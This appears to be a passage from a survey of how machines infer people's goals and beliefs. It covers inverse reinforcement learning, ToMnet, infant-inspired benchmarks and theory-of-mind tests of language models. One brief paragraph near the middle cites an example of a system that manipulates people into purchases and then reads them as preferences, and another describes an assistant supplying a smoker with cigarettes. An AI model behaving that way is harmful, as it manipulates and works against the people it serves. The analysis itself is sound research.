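where c is larger when choices depend more sharply on the reward. Better models of people then guarantee a smaller limit on the error. To check this on real behaviour, they recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and inferred the position of the pad from a program trained to imitate them. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer that took them for expert pilots would look for the pad in the wrong place. As Hong and colleagues made the observer's model more like the real players, the error shrank, with no sign of a sudden disaster.

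Skalse and Abate (2024), however, concluded from a more general analysis in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild mistakes in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. Hong and colleagues had set aside the ordinary ambiguity of rewards by assuming that a perfect model would lead to a single answer. They also found a simple navigation problem in which their condition on choices fails. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with systematic biases and an observer that treated them as merely noisy. The observer sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. Before relying on the guarantee, an engineer would therefore have to know that its conditions hold for the people in question.

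### Where the missing assumptions might come from

People attribute desires to one another all day and often agree about who is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share *normative assumptions* about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly reasonable behaviour. Infants' expectation that agents act efficiently looks like one of these, and it is enough to rule out the anti-rational Ines. On the simulation account of theory of mind, people may get many of the rest without extra effort, by assuming that others want much the same things and make much the same mistakes as they do. A machine doesn't share human weaknesses, so engineers would have to build these assumptions in or find a way for it to learn them.

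Giving a machine our own assumptions about people seems unavoidable, but it would make the machine only as good a judge as we are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. They also cite studies in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Since people's assumptions differ, the machine would have to use those of particular people.

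Researchers can also model particular errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models false beliefs and a kind of impatience in which a reward delayed by d days shrinks to 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If k is 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days, which feels like $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which feels like $3.23. Someone like this may plan to eat at a vegetarian café but give in when they pass a doughnut shop.

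In one test, a simulated person ate at the doughnut shop twice and once reached the café by a longer route that avoided the shop. An observer who didn't know about temptation would infer that the person preferred doughnuts and dismiss the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. Of fifty human judges, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of seven points, so they may have been evenly split. Even so, about half rejected the rule that people want whatever they choose most often.

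Each kind of error that a model allows for adds another possible explanation of the same actions. When judges knew nothing of the person's history or knowledge, they mainly explained the walk into the doughnut shop by supposing that the person didn't know a nearer branch was open, or liked this branch better. Evans and colleagues' model ranked the explanations similarly. Such a model makes fewer unfair inferences, but it needs more evidence to reach any firm conclusion.

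Sequential Inverse Plan Search does the same for limited planning. In one example from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key to get closer, without realising that it needed to collect two more, and gets stuck. Methods that assume every goal is achievable can't explain this, but Sequential Inverse Plan Search still identifies the blue gem as the goal. A robot needs this ability to help someone whose plan is failing.

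Mistakes can even help reveal what a person wants. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with one of four preferences about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they preferred, so an observer with the correct model of them gave the true preference a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the probability the observer typically gave the true preference rose to 50%. The observer had to know which kind of bias to look for, but in Chan and colleagues' smaller simulations it often did well even when it assumed the wrong strength.

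Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the errors from data. Their simulated people moved around grids containing good and bad squares, and a neural network learned how they planned. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the method needed more than behaviour alone. In one version, they first trained the network on thousands of examples labelled with what the person wanted. In another, they started with a nearly perfect planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. They scored each method by acting on the inferred rewards and measuring the share of the best possible true reward this earned. Averaged over twelve kinds of simulated people, the two versions earned about 90% and 86%. With the same network, assuming perfect planning earned 67%, and assuming the noisy-choice rule earned 80%.

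So learning the errors was better than assuming the wrong ones. But for people who planned perfectly, an exact planner earned 98% and the learned ones about 87%, because the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. The method also assumes that people make the same errors across similar tasks, and Shah and colleagues tested it only in simulation. Networks have improved a great deal since 2019, which should reduce the inaccuracy, but the method still needs a starting assumption.

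We could also ask Ines. This helps a lot in practice: "Where's my cup?" immediately clears up what her walk leaves uncertain. It works because we assume that she means what she says and knows what she wants. In a formal model, speech is another action, and an anti-rational Ines would say the opposite of what served her. Chan and colleagues note that experimenters who ask people about their rewards need to understand the biases in the answers too, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions.

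We could also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and think her cards are better than Bob's. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he will because he seems confident. She takes the same action in both cases, though her desires are opposite. If we could read the program she runs and saw that it estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were good, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which part of the program represented the cards, which is very hard to establish in a human brain.

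### Good predictions, wrong desires

Shah and colleagues' results also show how far prediction and understanding can separate. After inferring rewards, they moved the walls in the grids and tested how often each method predicted the person's next step. These are the results for a simulated person who planned perfectly:

| Method | Steps predicted correctly | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
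| Network with no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Network that began with a nearly perfect planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that best predicted the person's steps was almost useless for inferring what the person wanted. Presumably the network had encoded rewards in a way that only its own planner could decode. The exact planner's low score is partly an artefact, because several steps are often equally good and the person takes only one of them. Even so, anyone who compared the methods by prediction alone would have chosen the one that was worst at inferring those wants.

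Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day but wishes to stop. A model that attributes a strong desire for cigarettes to this person will predict their behaviour very accurately, but an assistant that acts on the model will keep them supplied with cigarettes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns of a similar mistake in models of travel. If a model leaves out what people believe or are able to do, the rewards it infers can reflect those beliefs and constraints as well as people's preferences. Someone who takes the bus because they haven't heard of the new train will appear to like buses, and the model will predict their trips correctly until they learn about the train.

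Economists need the correct preferences to predict how people would respond to a policy that hasn't been tried. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had been very high for so long that past behaviour revealed little about what a lower tax would do. The researchers estimated what buyers wanted and calculated that a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax would leave most people better off. If the inferred preferences are wrong, that conclusion could be wrong too, even if the model fits the years of high tax well.

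Recent theory has mostly made these limits more exact. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out which differences in reward cannot be determined from behaviour under each standard behavioural model. It concludes that removing all ambiguity and all false assumptions is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has a more modest goal. In a game with a leader and a follower, it looks for a reward function that would make the follower respond in roughly the same way as the true one, even if the two functions differ. This can still fail if the observer only sees one fixed pair of strategies.

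A machine that acts on its inferences also changes the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of manipulative advertising, where a system pushes people into buying something and then takes the purchases as evidence that they like it.

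## Do machines predict agents' actions as infants do?

An inverse planner requires a person to specify how agents choose their actions. A neural network can instead learn to predict actions from recordings of many agents. If goals affect what agents do next, the network may learn to detect those goals without anyone describing them. Researchers have tested both kinds of system on animations modelled on infant experiments, and one group showed the same animations to infants.

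### Learning from many agents

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (*Machine Theory of Mind*, 2018) trained a network called *ToMnet* to predict agents' behaviour from their past behaviour. ToMnet had no built-in notion of belief or desire. The agents were computer programs that moved around mazes of 11 by 11 squares containing walls and coloured objects, and ToMnet received the exact position of everything in the maze.

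ToMnet consists of three networks. The *character network* takes recordings of an agent in earlier mazes, converts each one into a list of numbers, and adds the lists together to summarise what kind of agent it is. The *mental-state network* makes a similar list from what the agent has done so far in the current maze. The *prediction network* combines both lists with the maze's current layout. It gives probabilities for the agent's next step and for which object the agent will take, and estimates which squares the agent will pass through. The names describe what the researchers hoped each network would do. Training adjusted all three together to make the predictions more accurate, but did not require the mental-state network's list to represent beliefs.

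ToMnet was trained on many different agents, so it couldn't rely on memorising one agent's habits. It had to learn what the agents had in common and how to work out the rest from a few recordings, which correspond roughly to the prior and the posterior in Bayesian inference. Some agents moved at random, but each tended to move in certain directions more than others. These agents were simple enough that Rabinowitz and colleagues could calculate the ideal Bayesian predictions, and ToMnet's predictions came close to them.

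In another experiment the agents planned perfectly. Each object gave an agent a reward between 0 and 1, and most agents had a penalty of 0.01 for every step. For one agent in five the penalty was 0.5, so two steps cancelled out the largest possible reward, and the agent generally took the nearest object. ToMnet could tell the two kinds apart from a single recording. If an agent had made a long trip to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would do so again. An inverse planner would reach the same conclusions by adding up penalties and rewards, but ToMnet wasn't programmed to do this.

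### A false-belief test in a grid world

For the false-belief experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that were themselves neural networks. The agents had learned by trial and error to go to a marked square first and then to their preferred object. They could remember what they had seen, but they could see only two squares in each direction. When an agent stepped on the marked square, the objects had a one-in-ten chance of instantly changing places. An agent too far away to see this would at first head for its preferred object's old position.

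The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 of these agents and tested it on 40 others, in mazes modelled on the Sally-Anne story. The agent saw its favourite blue object, walked away to the marked square, and would normally then turn back. It became much less likely to turn back if it saw the objects change places, but behaved as usual if they did so out of its view. ToMnet's predictions showed the same pattern, although its input included the object's new position. An observer that assumed the agent always knew where the objects were would have expected it to change course in both cases.

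Training on examples of false belief can't fully explain this. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a paper that describes repeating the experiment with a similar network, ToMnet-N, which also predicted agents' paths accurately. The paper attributes this accuracy mostly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which involved false beliefs. But Rabinowitz and colleagues had also trained a ToMnet on mazes where the objects never changed places, and its predictions followed much the same pattern.

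It is less clear what ToMnet had learned. In these mazes, whether an agent could see something depended only on how far away it was. A network could pass by learning that changes more than two squares away don't affect an agent's next step, without representing what the agent sees or believes. A further experiment partly addresses this objection by mixing agents that could see different distances, so that ToMnet had to work out from each agent's past behaviour how far it could see. ToMnet then made different predictions for different agents when the same change happened at the same distance. But it could have done this by learning how close a change must be to affect each agent. That rule would fail in a kitchen if Ines were standing beside the closed dishwasher, because the cup inside would be close to her but out of sight.

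ToMnet's predictions were also less sharp than the agents' behaviour. It gave distant changes some influence on agents that couldn't have seen them.

The original ToMnet predicted only behaviour, so it could not report what an agent believed. To add this ability, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to output their best estimate of where each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict these estimates from the agents' movements. ToMnet learned to do so, and it attributed more false beliefs to agents with a narrower view. But this training required a record of what each agent believed, which nobody has for Ines. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that no system could predict a person's beliefs about every aspect of the world.

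The ToMnet experiments show that a network can learn from behaviour alone to predict actions based on false beliefs, but not that it has a notion of belief it could apply to a new kind of agent or a new way of being misinformed. The test mazes were also much like the training mazes, so ToMnet hardly needed to generalise.

### Two benchmarks modelled on infant studies

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, set out to test generalisation properly. Their short silent videos show simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarization trials and then a test trial with either an expected or an unexpected outcome. There are six tasks:

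| Task | Familiarization | Expected outcome | Unexpected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Agent always goes to the same one of two objects | Objects have switched places, and agent goes to its usual object | Agent goes to the other object, in the usual place |
| Multi-agent | Agent always goes to the same object | A new agent goes to the other object | The familiar agent goes to the other object |
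| Inaccessible goal | Agent always goes to the same object | That object is walled in, and agent goes to the other | Agent goes to the other although both are in reach |
| Efficient agent | Agent goes round a barrier | Barrier has gone, and agent goes straight to the object | Agent still takes the detour |
| Inefficient agent | One agent takes necessary detours, another takes needless ones | The second agent takes a needless detour | The first agent takes a needless detour |
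| Instrumental action | Agent fetches a key to remove a barrier round an object | Barrier has gone, and agent goes straight to the object | Agent still fetches the key |

A machine's surprise is its prediction error, usually its largest error during the test trial. The machine gets a pair of outcomes right if this error is larger for the unexpected outcome, so guessing scores 50%.

The design prevents several shortcuts from working. As in the infant studies, an observer that expects the same movement again will usually get the answer wrong. In one version of the efficiency task, the efficient and inefficient paths take equally long, so an observer cannot tell them apart by duration. The instrumental task includes trials in which the barrier still surrounds the object, so fetching the key is sensible. A machine that always expects agents to go straight to objects will fail these trials.

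Machines can train on 28,000 background episodes, all with expected outcomes. These episodes present the elements of each task separately. In one set, an agent chooses between two objects right next to it, and in another it travels across the grid to a single object. To pass the preference task, a machine has to combine these elements and predict that the agent will travel to the object it prefers.

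*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) took a similar approach with three-dimensional animations. A ball, cone or cube jumps over walls and gaps, climbs ramps and crosses platforms to reach objects. The four scenarios come from infant experiments by Woodward, Gergely, Csibra, Liu and their colleagues. The scenarios concern preferences, efficient paths, obstacles hidden behind a screen, and what an agent's efforts reveal about what it wants.

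AGENT has thirteen types of trial, many designed to expose a particular shortcut. For example, a machine might learn that agents jump whenever there is a wall, so one type of efficiency trial puts the wall out of the agent's way and another gives the wall a door. A machine might also expect the path closest to a straight line, so in another type the surprising agent moves straight through the wall. In trials with hidden obstacles, a machine might be surprised whenever the screen falls to reveal nothing, so some trials reveal an obstacle too small to justify the agent's detour.

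Neither benchmark tests reasoning about beliefs. The agents apparently know where everything is, so a machine with a perfect score on both could still expect Ines to go to the dishwasher.

### Results on AGENT

Shu and colleagues asked 300 adults to rate how surprising the agents' behaviour was in 240 of the test trials, with ten people rating each. Nobody saw both versions of a trial. The average rating was higher for the surprising version in every pair, and the researchers estimated that a single person would rate the surprising version higher in 91% of pairs.

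They then compared two systems. ToMnet-G is a version of ToMnet that represents a scene as separate things, each with a type, a position and a colour. BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge) adds a physics simulator to an inverse planner. It rebuilds the scene from simple blocks and balls, then tries different values for gravity, friction, weight, the agent's rewards and how much the agent minds exerting force. For each combination, it plans the agent's best path. It uses the familiarization videos to find which combinations best explain the agent's behaviour. Its surprise is the average distance between the paths they predict and the one the agent takes.

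| What the systems trained on | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| All types of trial | 90% | 96% |
| All but the tested type, within one scenario | 65% | 94% |
| All but the tested scenario | 71% | 94% |

When trained on every type of trial, ToMnet-G did about as well as a single person, but Shu and colleagues' control trials showed that it was using the obstacle as a cue instead of the agent's earlier choices. It was right every time on the two types of preference trial in which the agent's less preferred object was also harder to reach, but scored only 57% and 67% when both objects were equally hard to reach. Across trial types, BIPaCK's accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 with people's accuracy, compared with only 0.06 for ToMnet-G.

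Its worst result came when the researchers trained it on every efficiency trial except those in which an agent moves through a wall, then tested it on those. It scored 5%, so it nearly always rated passing through a solid wall as *less* surprising than a possible path. Such consistent errors require a consistent expectation, probably that agents take the straightest path. That expectation fits intuitive psychology fairly well but ignores intuitive physics. BIPaCK scored 100% on the same trials because its simulator doesn't allow objects to pass through each other.

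BIPaCK performed worst when the wall was low. It estimated the effort of the agent's actions inaccurately, so it sometimes predicted that the agent would go around a wall that the agent actually jumped over.

Both systems received the exact positions of everything in the scene, so difficulty interpreting images doesn't explain ToMnet-G's failures. The comparison was uneven, though, because BIPaCK had a built-in planner, a simulator and the assumption that agents' goals are objects, whereas ToMnet-G had to learn all of this from 1,920 training trials. Shu and colleagues state that training from scratch on their data alone will not work, and recommend either building in more knowledge or also training on other data.

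### Infants on the same videos

Stojnić and colleagues showed videos from the Baby Intuitions Benchmark to 58 11-month-olds in 288 sessions, with nearly fifty infants completing each task. The infants looked reliably longer at the unexpected outcome in only two of the six tasks, those on preference and efficient paths. Infants had done the same on these two tasks in an earlier, smaller experiment.

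The researchers suggest a reason for each of the other results. In the multi-agent task, infants tended to look longer at the outcome meant to be expected, perhaps because only that outcome included a new agent. In the task with the inaccessible object, the barriers moved between familiarization and test, so infants may have taken the scene for a different place where the agent might want different things. In the instrumental task, infants had never handled a key like the one on the screen and may not have understood what it did. For the inefficient agent, infants saw a slightly different test from the machines, in which one agent took either an efficient or an inefficient path. They did not look reliably longer at either path, and their responses did not differ measurably from those to the efficient agent.

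Stojnić and colleagues take this last result to show that infants expect even a previously inefficient agent to act efficiently in a new setting. This interpretation goes a little beyond the evidence, because failing to find a difference between two tasks doesn't show that infants treat them alike.

They also tested three networks based on ToMnet. Two predicted the agent's next movement, and the third predicted the next frame of the video. The researchers put the networks' surprise and the infants' looking times on a common scale and calculated the typical difference between them across the six tasks. It was 0.297 for the video network and 0.319 and 0.492 for the two movement networks. An imaginary observer that was equally surprised by everything was closer to the infants, with a difference of 0.143.

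The networks resembled infants less than an observer with no expectations did, partly because the infants showed little or no difference in surprise on most of the tasks. The networks were also more surprised by inefficient paths than the infants were, which made them less similar to the infants even though they had the right expectation. An observer that passed every task with confidence would probably have differed from the infants too.

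The preference task is better evidence of a real gap, because only the infants passed it. According to Gandhi and colleagues, the two networks that processed each recording in sequence predicted about 70% of the time that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of which object it had chosen before. The third predicted that the agent would return to the same place, a mistake that Woodward's experiment had ruled out for infants. All three networks had learned to predict the background episodes well.

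### A Bayesian model of preferences and efficiency

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built an inverse planning model for this benchmark. The model is *hierarchical*, meaning it infers an agent's lasting preferences and efficiency as well as its goal in each trial. For each new agent, it starts again from the general prior.

The model scores each test trial on three kinds of surprise: how far its probabilities for the agent's goal shift during the trial, how far its estimate of the agent's efficiency shifts, and how improbable the agent's movements are overall. It converts each into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies the three, so one serious surprise makes the whole trial implausible.

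In the earlier example, an agent has chosen a blue object over a red one eight times, so blue has a 90% chance of being its next goal. If the agent goes to the red object, nine-tenths of the probability shifts, and with the researchers' settings the plausibility of its goal is about 1%. If it goes to the blue object, only a tenth shifts and the plausibility is about 99%. For a new agent, the two objects start out equally likely, so half the probability shifts whichever one it chooses, and the plausibility is about 51%. The model's surprise is therefore higher when the familiar agent goes to the red object than when a new agent does, as the multi-agent task requires.

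The next table compares the model's scores with those of the three original networks and two later ones. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) tested a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of earlier frames are relevant to the current one. *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) introduced IRENE, a network that represents each scene as a set of objects and the spatial relations between them. The last column shows whether infants looked reliably longer at the unexpected outcome.

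| Task | Bayesian model | Three original networks | Video transformer | IRENE | Infants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 99.7% | 26.3–48.3% | 80.8% | 48.5% | Yes |
| Multi-agent | 99.2% | 48.2–50.3% | 49.2% | 74.9% | No |
| Inaccessible goal | 99.7% | 74.0–81.6% | 85.5% | 85.8% | No |
| Efficient agent (repeats its old path) | 94.9% | 92.8–99.2% | 97.5% | 98.1% | Yes |
| Inefficient agent | 96.6% | 50.1–73.8% | 34.1% | 85.7% | No |
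| Instrumental action | 98.5% | 67.0–79.9% | 84.7% | 71.5% | No |

The Bayesian model passed four tasks on which 11-month-olds showed no reliable success, so its scores overstate how closely it matches those infants. The benchmark's "correct" answers come from earlier studies, many of which tested a single ability with live actors, puppets or more lifelike animations. A machine that gives all of these answers matches the expectations that psychologists attribute to infants based on those studies, but it doesn't behave like any group of infants who have watched the benchmark's videos. The benchmark is therefore better for testing competence than for measuring resemblance to infants.

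### How fair was the comparison?

The Bayesian model had substantial advantages over the three original networks. It started with exact positions, the rules of the grid and a formula for how agents choose their actions, while the networks worked from images. To set the model's thresholds for surprise, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also generated 220 artificial episodes similar to those in the test, including some implausible ones, whereas the networks trained only on plausible episodes.

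Bortoletto and colleagues left the Bayesian model out of their comparison because of its strong assumptions and its specially designed measure of surprise. That was reasonable for a comparison of learning systems. But the model's scores clearly show that a small set of assumptions about goals, preferences and efficiency is enough to solve these tasks once a machine knows what is in the scene. They can't show that inverse planning would beat a network if both had the same information and had to discover the rules for themselves.

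The Bayesian model probably did better on the preference task mostly because of its assumptions about agents, rather than its exact information about the scene. Among the later networks, IRENE also received exact positions, colours and shapes from the benchmark's data files, yet it did no better than chance on this task. The video transformer worked from images and got about 81%, or 82% if its surprise was averaged over the whole trial, so having to interpret images doesn't explain why the earlier networks failed to learn preferences.

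### What the later networks learned

The video transformer succeeded on the preference task but performed at chance on the multi-agent task, which tests whether a model ties preferences to specific agents. Hein and Diepold examined the frames it predicted and found one likely cause. In about 28% of cases, the predicted frames showed the familiar agent instead of the new one.

The model did better on the instrumental task, scoring 93% with averaged surprise, but partly for the wrong reasons. In 47% of cases, at least one of its predictions for the agent's first step was the position of the key. The key was usually far away, whereas in training it had always been right beside the agent. The model also often predicted that the barrier would vanish by the end, even if the agent had never used the key, because the barrier had always done so in training. A model can therefore score well on comparisons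 between pairs while making physically impossible predictions.

The transformer scored 34% on the inefficient agent, or 30% when its surprise was averaged, which is far below chance. Its surprise was slightly higher when a habitually inefficient agent took a needless detour than when an efficient one did. Hein and Diepold found that the network's first layers responded differently to the two agents, but the difference had almost disappeared by the later layers. They point out that expecting efficiency from everyone is closer to what Stojnić and colleagues concluded about infants. If that conclusion is right, the network scored lower on the benchmark because it responded more like an infant.

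IRENE had nearly the opposite strengths. It distinguished efficient from inefficient agents 86% of the time and scored 75% on the multi-agent task, which Bortoletto and colleagues interpret as learning which agent prefers which object. This is puzzling because IRENE failed the simpler preference task, and a model can hardly link a preference to an agent without detecting the preference. The explanation may be that the agent's preferred object stays in roughly the same place during familiarization in the preference task but moves around in the multi-agent task. IRENE may have learned preferences only when the preferred object's location varied, but its scores alone can't establish this.

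On the instrumental task, IRENE reached 84% when a barrier might be blocking the object, well above the 47–64% of the other networks. When there was no barrier, it fell to 78%, while the others scored about 98% or more. The original networks seem to have predicted that agents would always go straight to the object, which is correct when nothing is in the way. IRENE's lower score on these easier trials brought its average below those of the video transformer and two of the original networks.

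All of these networks were small and had little to learn from. The video transformer had about 772,000 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in a typical large language model, and it trained for around eighteen hours on six graphics cards. The three original networks and the two later ones learned about agents only from the benchmark's videos of shapes in a grid. An 11-month-old has nearly a year of experience with people and objects, and perhaps inherited expectations too. Gandhi and colleagues describe the background episodes as a generous substitute for the few minutes of familiarization that infants get in a laboratory, and never intended them to be a machine's only source of knowledge.

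These networks' failures are therefore weak evidence about learning in general. The networks learned to predict accurately on a narrow set of training scenes, but did not form expectations that carried over to new combinations of the same elements. A network with much broader training might. Testing it would still require control trials like AGENT's, because ToMnet-G matched a single person's overall accuracy without using the agent's earlier choices.

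## Do language and vision models know what people in a scene believe and want?

The networks trained on infant-style animations learned about agents only from moving shapes. Large language models have much broader training, because they learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, a good deal of it about people who want things, hide things and get things wrong. A *multimodal model*, a large pretrained model that takes images or video as well as text, also learns from pictures. Nobody programmed either kind of model to attribute beliefs, so researchers have had to test whether they do, first by asking them questions and more recently by examining what happens inside them.

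### The argument over stories

In 2023 Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models without anyone intending it. A model could pass the Sally-Anne test by remembering the story, so a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief stories. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 (2023) solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do.

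Tomer Ullman replied the same year by making small changes to the test stories. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 (2022) passed the original test, but in the altered version it still predicted that the person would believe the bag contained chocolate. Its correct answer to the original probably didn't depend on what the person could see.

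Melanie Sclar and colleagues later automated the search for such weaknesses. Their program varied who entered, left, spoke and moved things, and looked for the stories that were hardest for models. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that on those stories GPT-4o (2024) got 9% right and Llama 3.1 70B (2024) got none. Because the program searched for failures, these figures show that very hard stories exist, but they don't measure how often models fail on ordinary ones.

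Adults sometimes fail the altered stories too, according to a 2024 comparison by James Strachan and others that Sahin and colleagues cite. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an older experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, in which adults who knew where an object really was overestimated the probability that a mistaken character would search there. A single failure on an altered story is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability people have, but failing nearly all of the stories is stronger evidence.

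Newer models do much better on text. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 questions from Hi-ToM, a set of stories in which several people move objects, leave rooms and talk. Some questions ask where an object really is. The hardest ask what one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks, and so on through four levels of belief. GPT-4o answered 50% correctly and GPT-5.4 (2026) answered 87%. Larger models also seem to do better. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) covers 41 models whose weights are public. The larger ones were more sensitive to what a character could have known, according to a summary of the result in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026).

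### Who knows what in a conversation

In 2023 Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published FANToM, a test built from small talk. Somebody leaves the conversation, the others share some news, and the person comes back. The questions cover what a given participant believes about the news, which participants could answer a question about it, and which of them have the information. A strict score counts a case as correct only if the model answers every question about the same piece of news correctly. These questions all depend on who was present, so an observer who keeps a stable record of that should rarely get some right and others wrong.

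GPT-4 had the best strict score in 2023, at 12.3%. In a 2026 rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60%. The rerun covered only a fifth of the question sets and used a language model to grade the answers instead of the original's fixed text-matching rules. Some of the improvement may come from the change in grading, but hardly most of it.

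The usual figure for people is 87.5%, which would put GPT-5.5 about twenty points behind, but there is some disagreement about what that figure measures. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the human average per question and says that people score noticeably lower on the strict measure. If so, the actual gap is smaller.

The newer models did best when choosing between two options and worse when listing everyone who knew something. Their lists sometimes included people who didn't know and sometimes left out people who did. Claude Opus 4.8 listed Nathaniel as knowing about another speaker's time in Ecuador, though Nathaniel had joined after the story was over. In another conversation, GPT-5.5 left out a participant who had plainly been there, apparently because he never said he had understood. A few of the expected answers are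 also doubtful. In one conversation, a speaker greets Nina as if she were Elena, who had heard about his family's New Year tradition before leaving. The expected answer is that he thinks Nina doesn't know the tradition. The model answered that he thinks she does, which is reasonable if he has mixed the two women up.

### People in simulated homes

A story or transcript already describes the relevant events in words. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a test that DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme partly funded, removes some of that help. It uses 134 videos of a simulated person looking for everyday objects in a home. Each of the 600 questions comes with a clip, a written description of the home and the person's actions, and two possible answers, one much more likely than the other.

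In one clip, Emily walks past a wine glass on the kitchen table, opens and closes a cabinet, and heads for another. The question is whether she has been trying to get a wine glass or a cupcake. The video shows that she could see the glass and left it there, and the text says there is a cupcake in the microwave, where she hasn't looked. The cupcake is the better answer, but a model needs both the video and the text to be confident of it.

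Half of the questions are about goals, like this one. The rest are about beliefs and state the person's goal first. If Elizabeth wants wine and is about to open the fridge, she probably thinks there is wine in it, whether or not there is. As with the food trucks, one action is seldom enough to determine both what someone believes and what they want.

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to pairs of people, with 225 interactions and 900 three-choice questions. In one interaction, Kevin asks where the magazine is, Jessica sends him to the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. Jessica was hindering him if she knew what was in the cabinet, but she may have been trying to help if she was mistaken. Other questions are about what one person thinks another's goal is. For example, Sarah moves David's book from the desk to the coffee table, and if she meant to help, she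 must have thought he wanted it there. Shi and colleagues split the evidence between text and video so that neither is enough alone.

The table compares people with a leading model at the time of publication (GPT-4V for MMToM-QA, Gemini 1.5 Pro for MuMA-ToM) and with GPT-5.4, which Liao and colleagues tested without any added components.

| Questions | Guessing | People | Model at publication | GPT-5.4 (2026) |
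|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA: beliefs | 50% | 97.5% | 55.3% | 98.0% |
| MMToM-QA: goals | 50% | 88.5% | 34.7% | 49.7% |
| MuMA-ToM: beliefs | 33% | 98.9% | 78.9% | 89.7% |
| MuMA-ToM: helping or hindering | 33% | 94.4% | 43.9% | 84.7% |
| MuMA-ToM: beliefs about another's goal | 33% | 87.1% | 46.9% | 82.0% |

GPT-4V (2023) made systematic mistakes. When somebody was about to open a container, it answered 94% of the belief questions correctly if the object was inside and 13% if it wasn't. It seems to have treated the object's actual location as what the person believed. It also answered only 4% of questions correctly when a person opened a container, looked in and closed it without taking anything. A person who does this probably wants something that isn't in the container. Jin and colleagues suspect that GPT-4V identified one of the objects inside as the goal.

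GPT-5.4 no longer has trouble with beliefs, and it matches people on the belief questions in MMToM-QA, but it does no better than guessing on goals. In tests by Yi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) similarly scored 93.3% on beliefs and 51.5% on goals. Children understand goals before beliefs, though these goal questions are much harder than any used in infant studies.

The split also suggests that the models had not simply memorised the answers, since a model that had would have done well on the questions about goals too. Memorisation was a concern because MMToM-QA has been public since January 2024, so its questions could be in the training data of later models.

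Comparisons across research groups need more care. Shi and colleagues measured GPT-4o's score on MuMA-ToM at 50.6%, Liao and colleagues at 63.6%, and Yi and colleagues at 41.8%. A ten-point difference between two models therefore means very little if different teams tested them. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is more reliable because Liao and colleagues tested both. The score rose from 44.0% to 73.8% on MMToM-QA and from 63.6% to 85.5% on MuMA-ToM.

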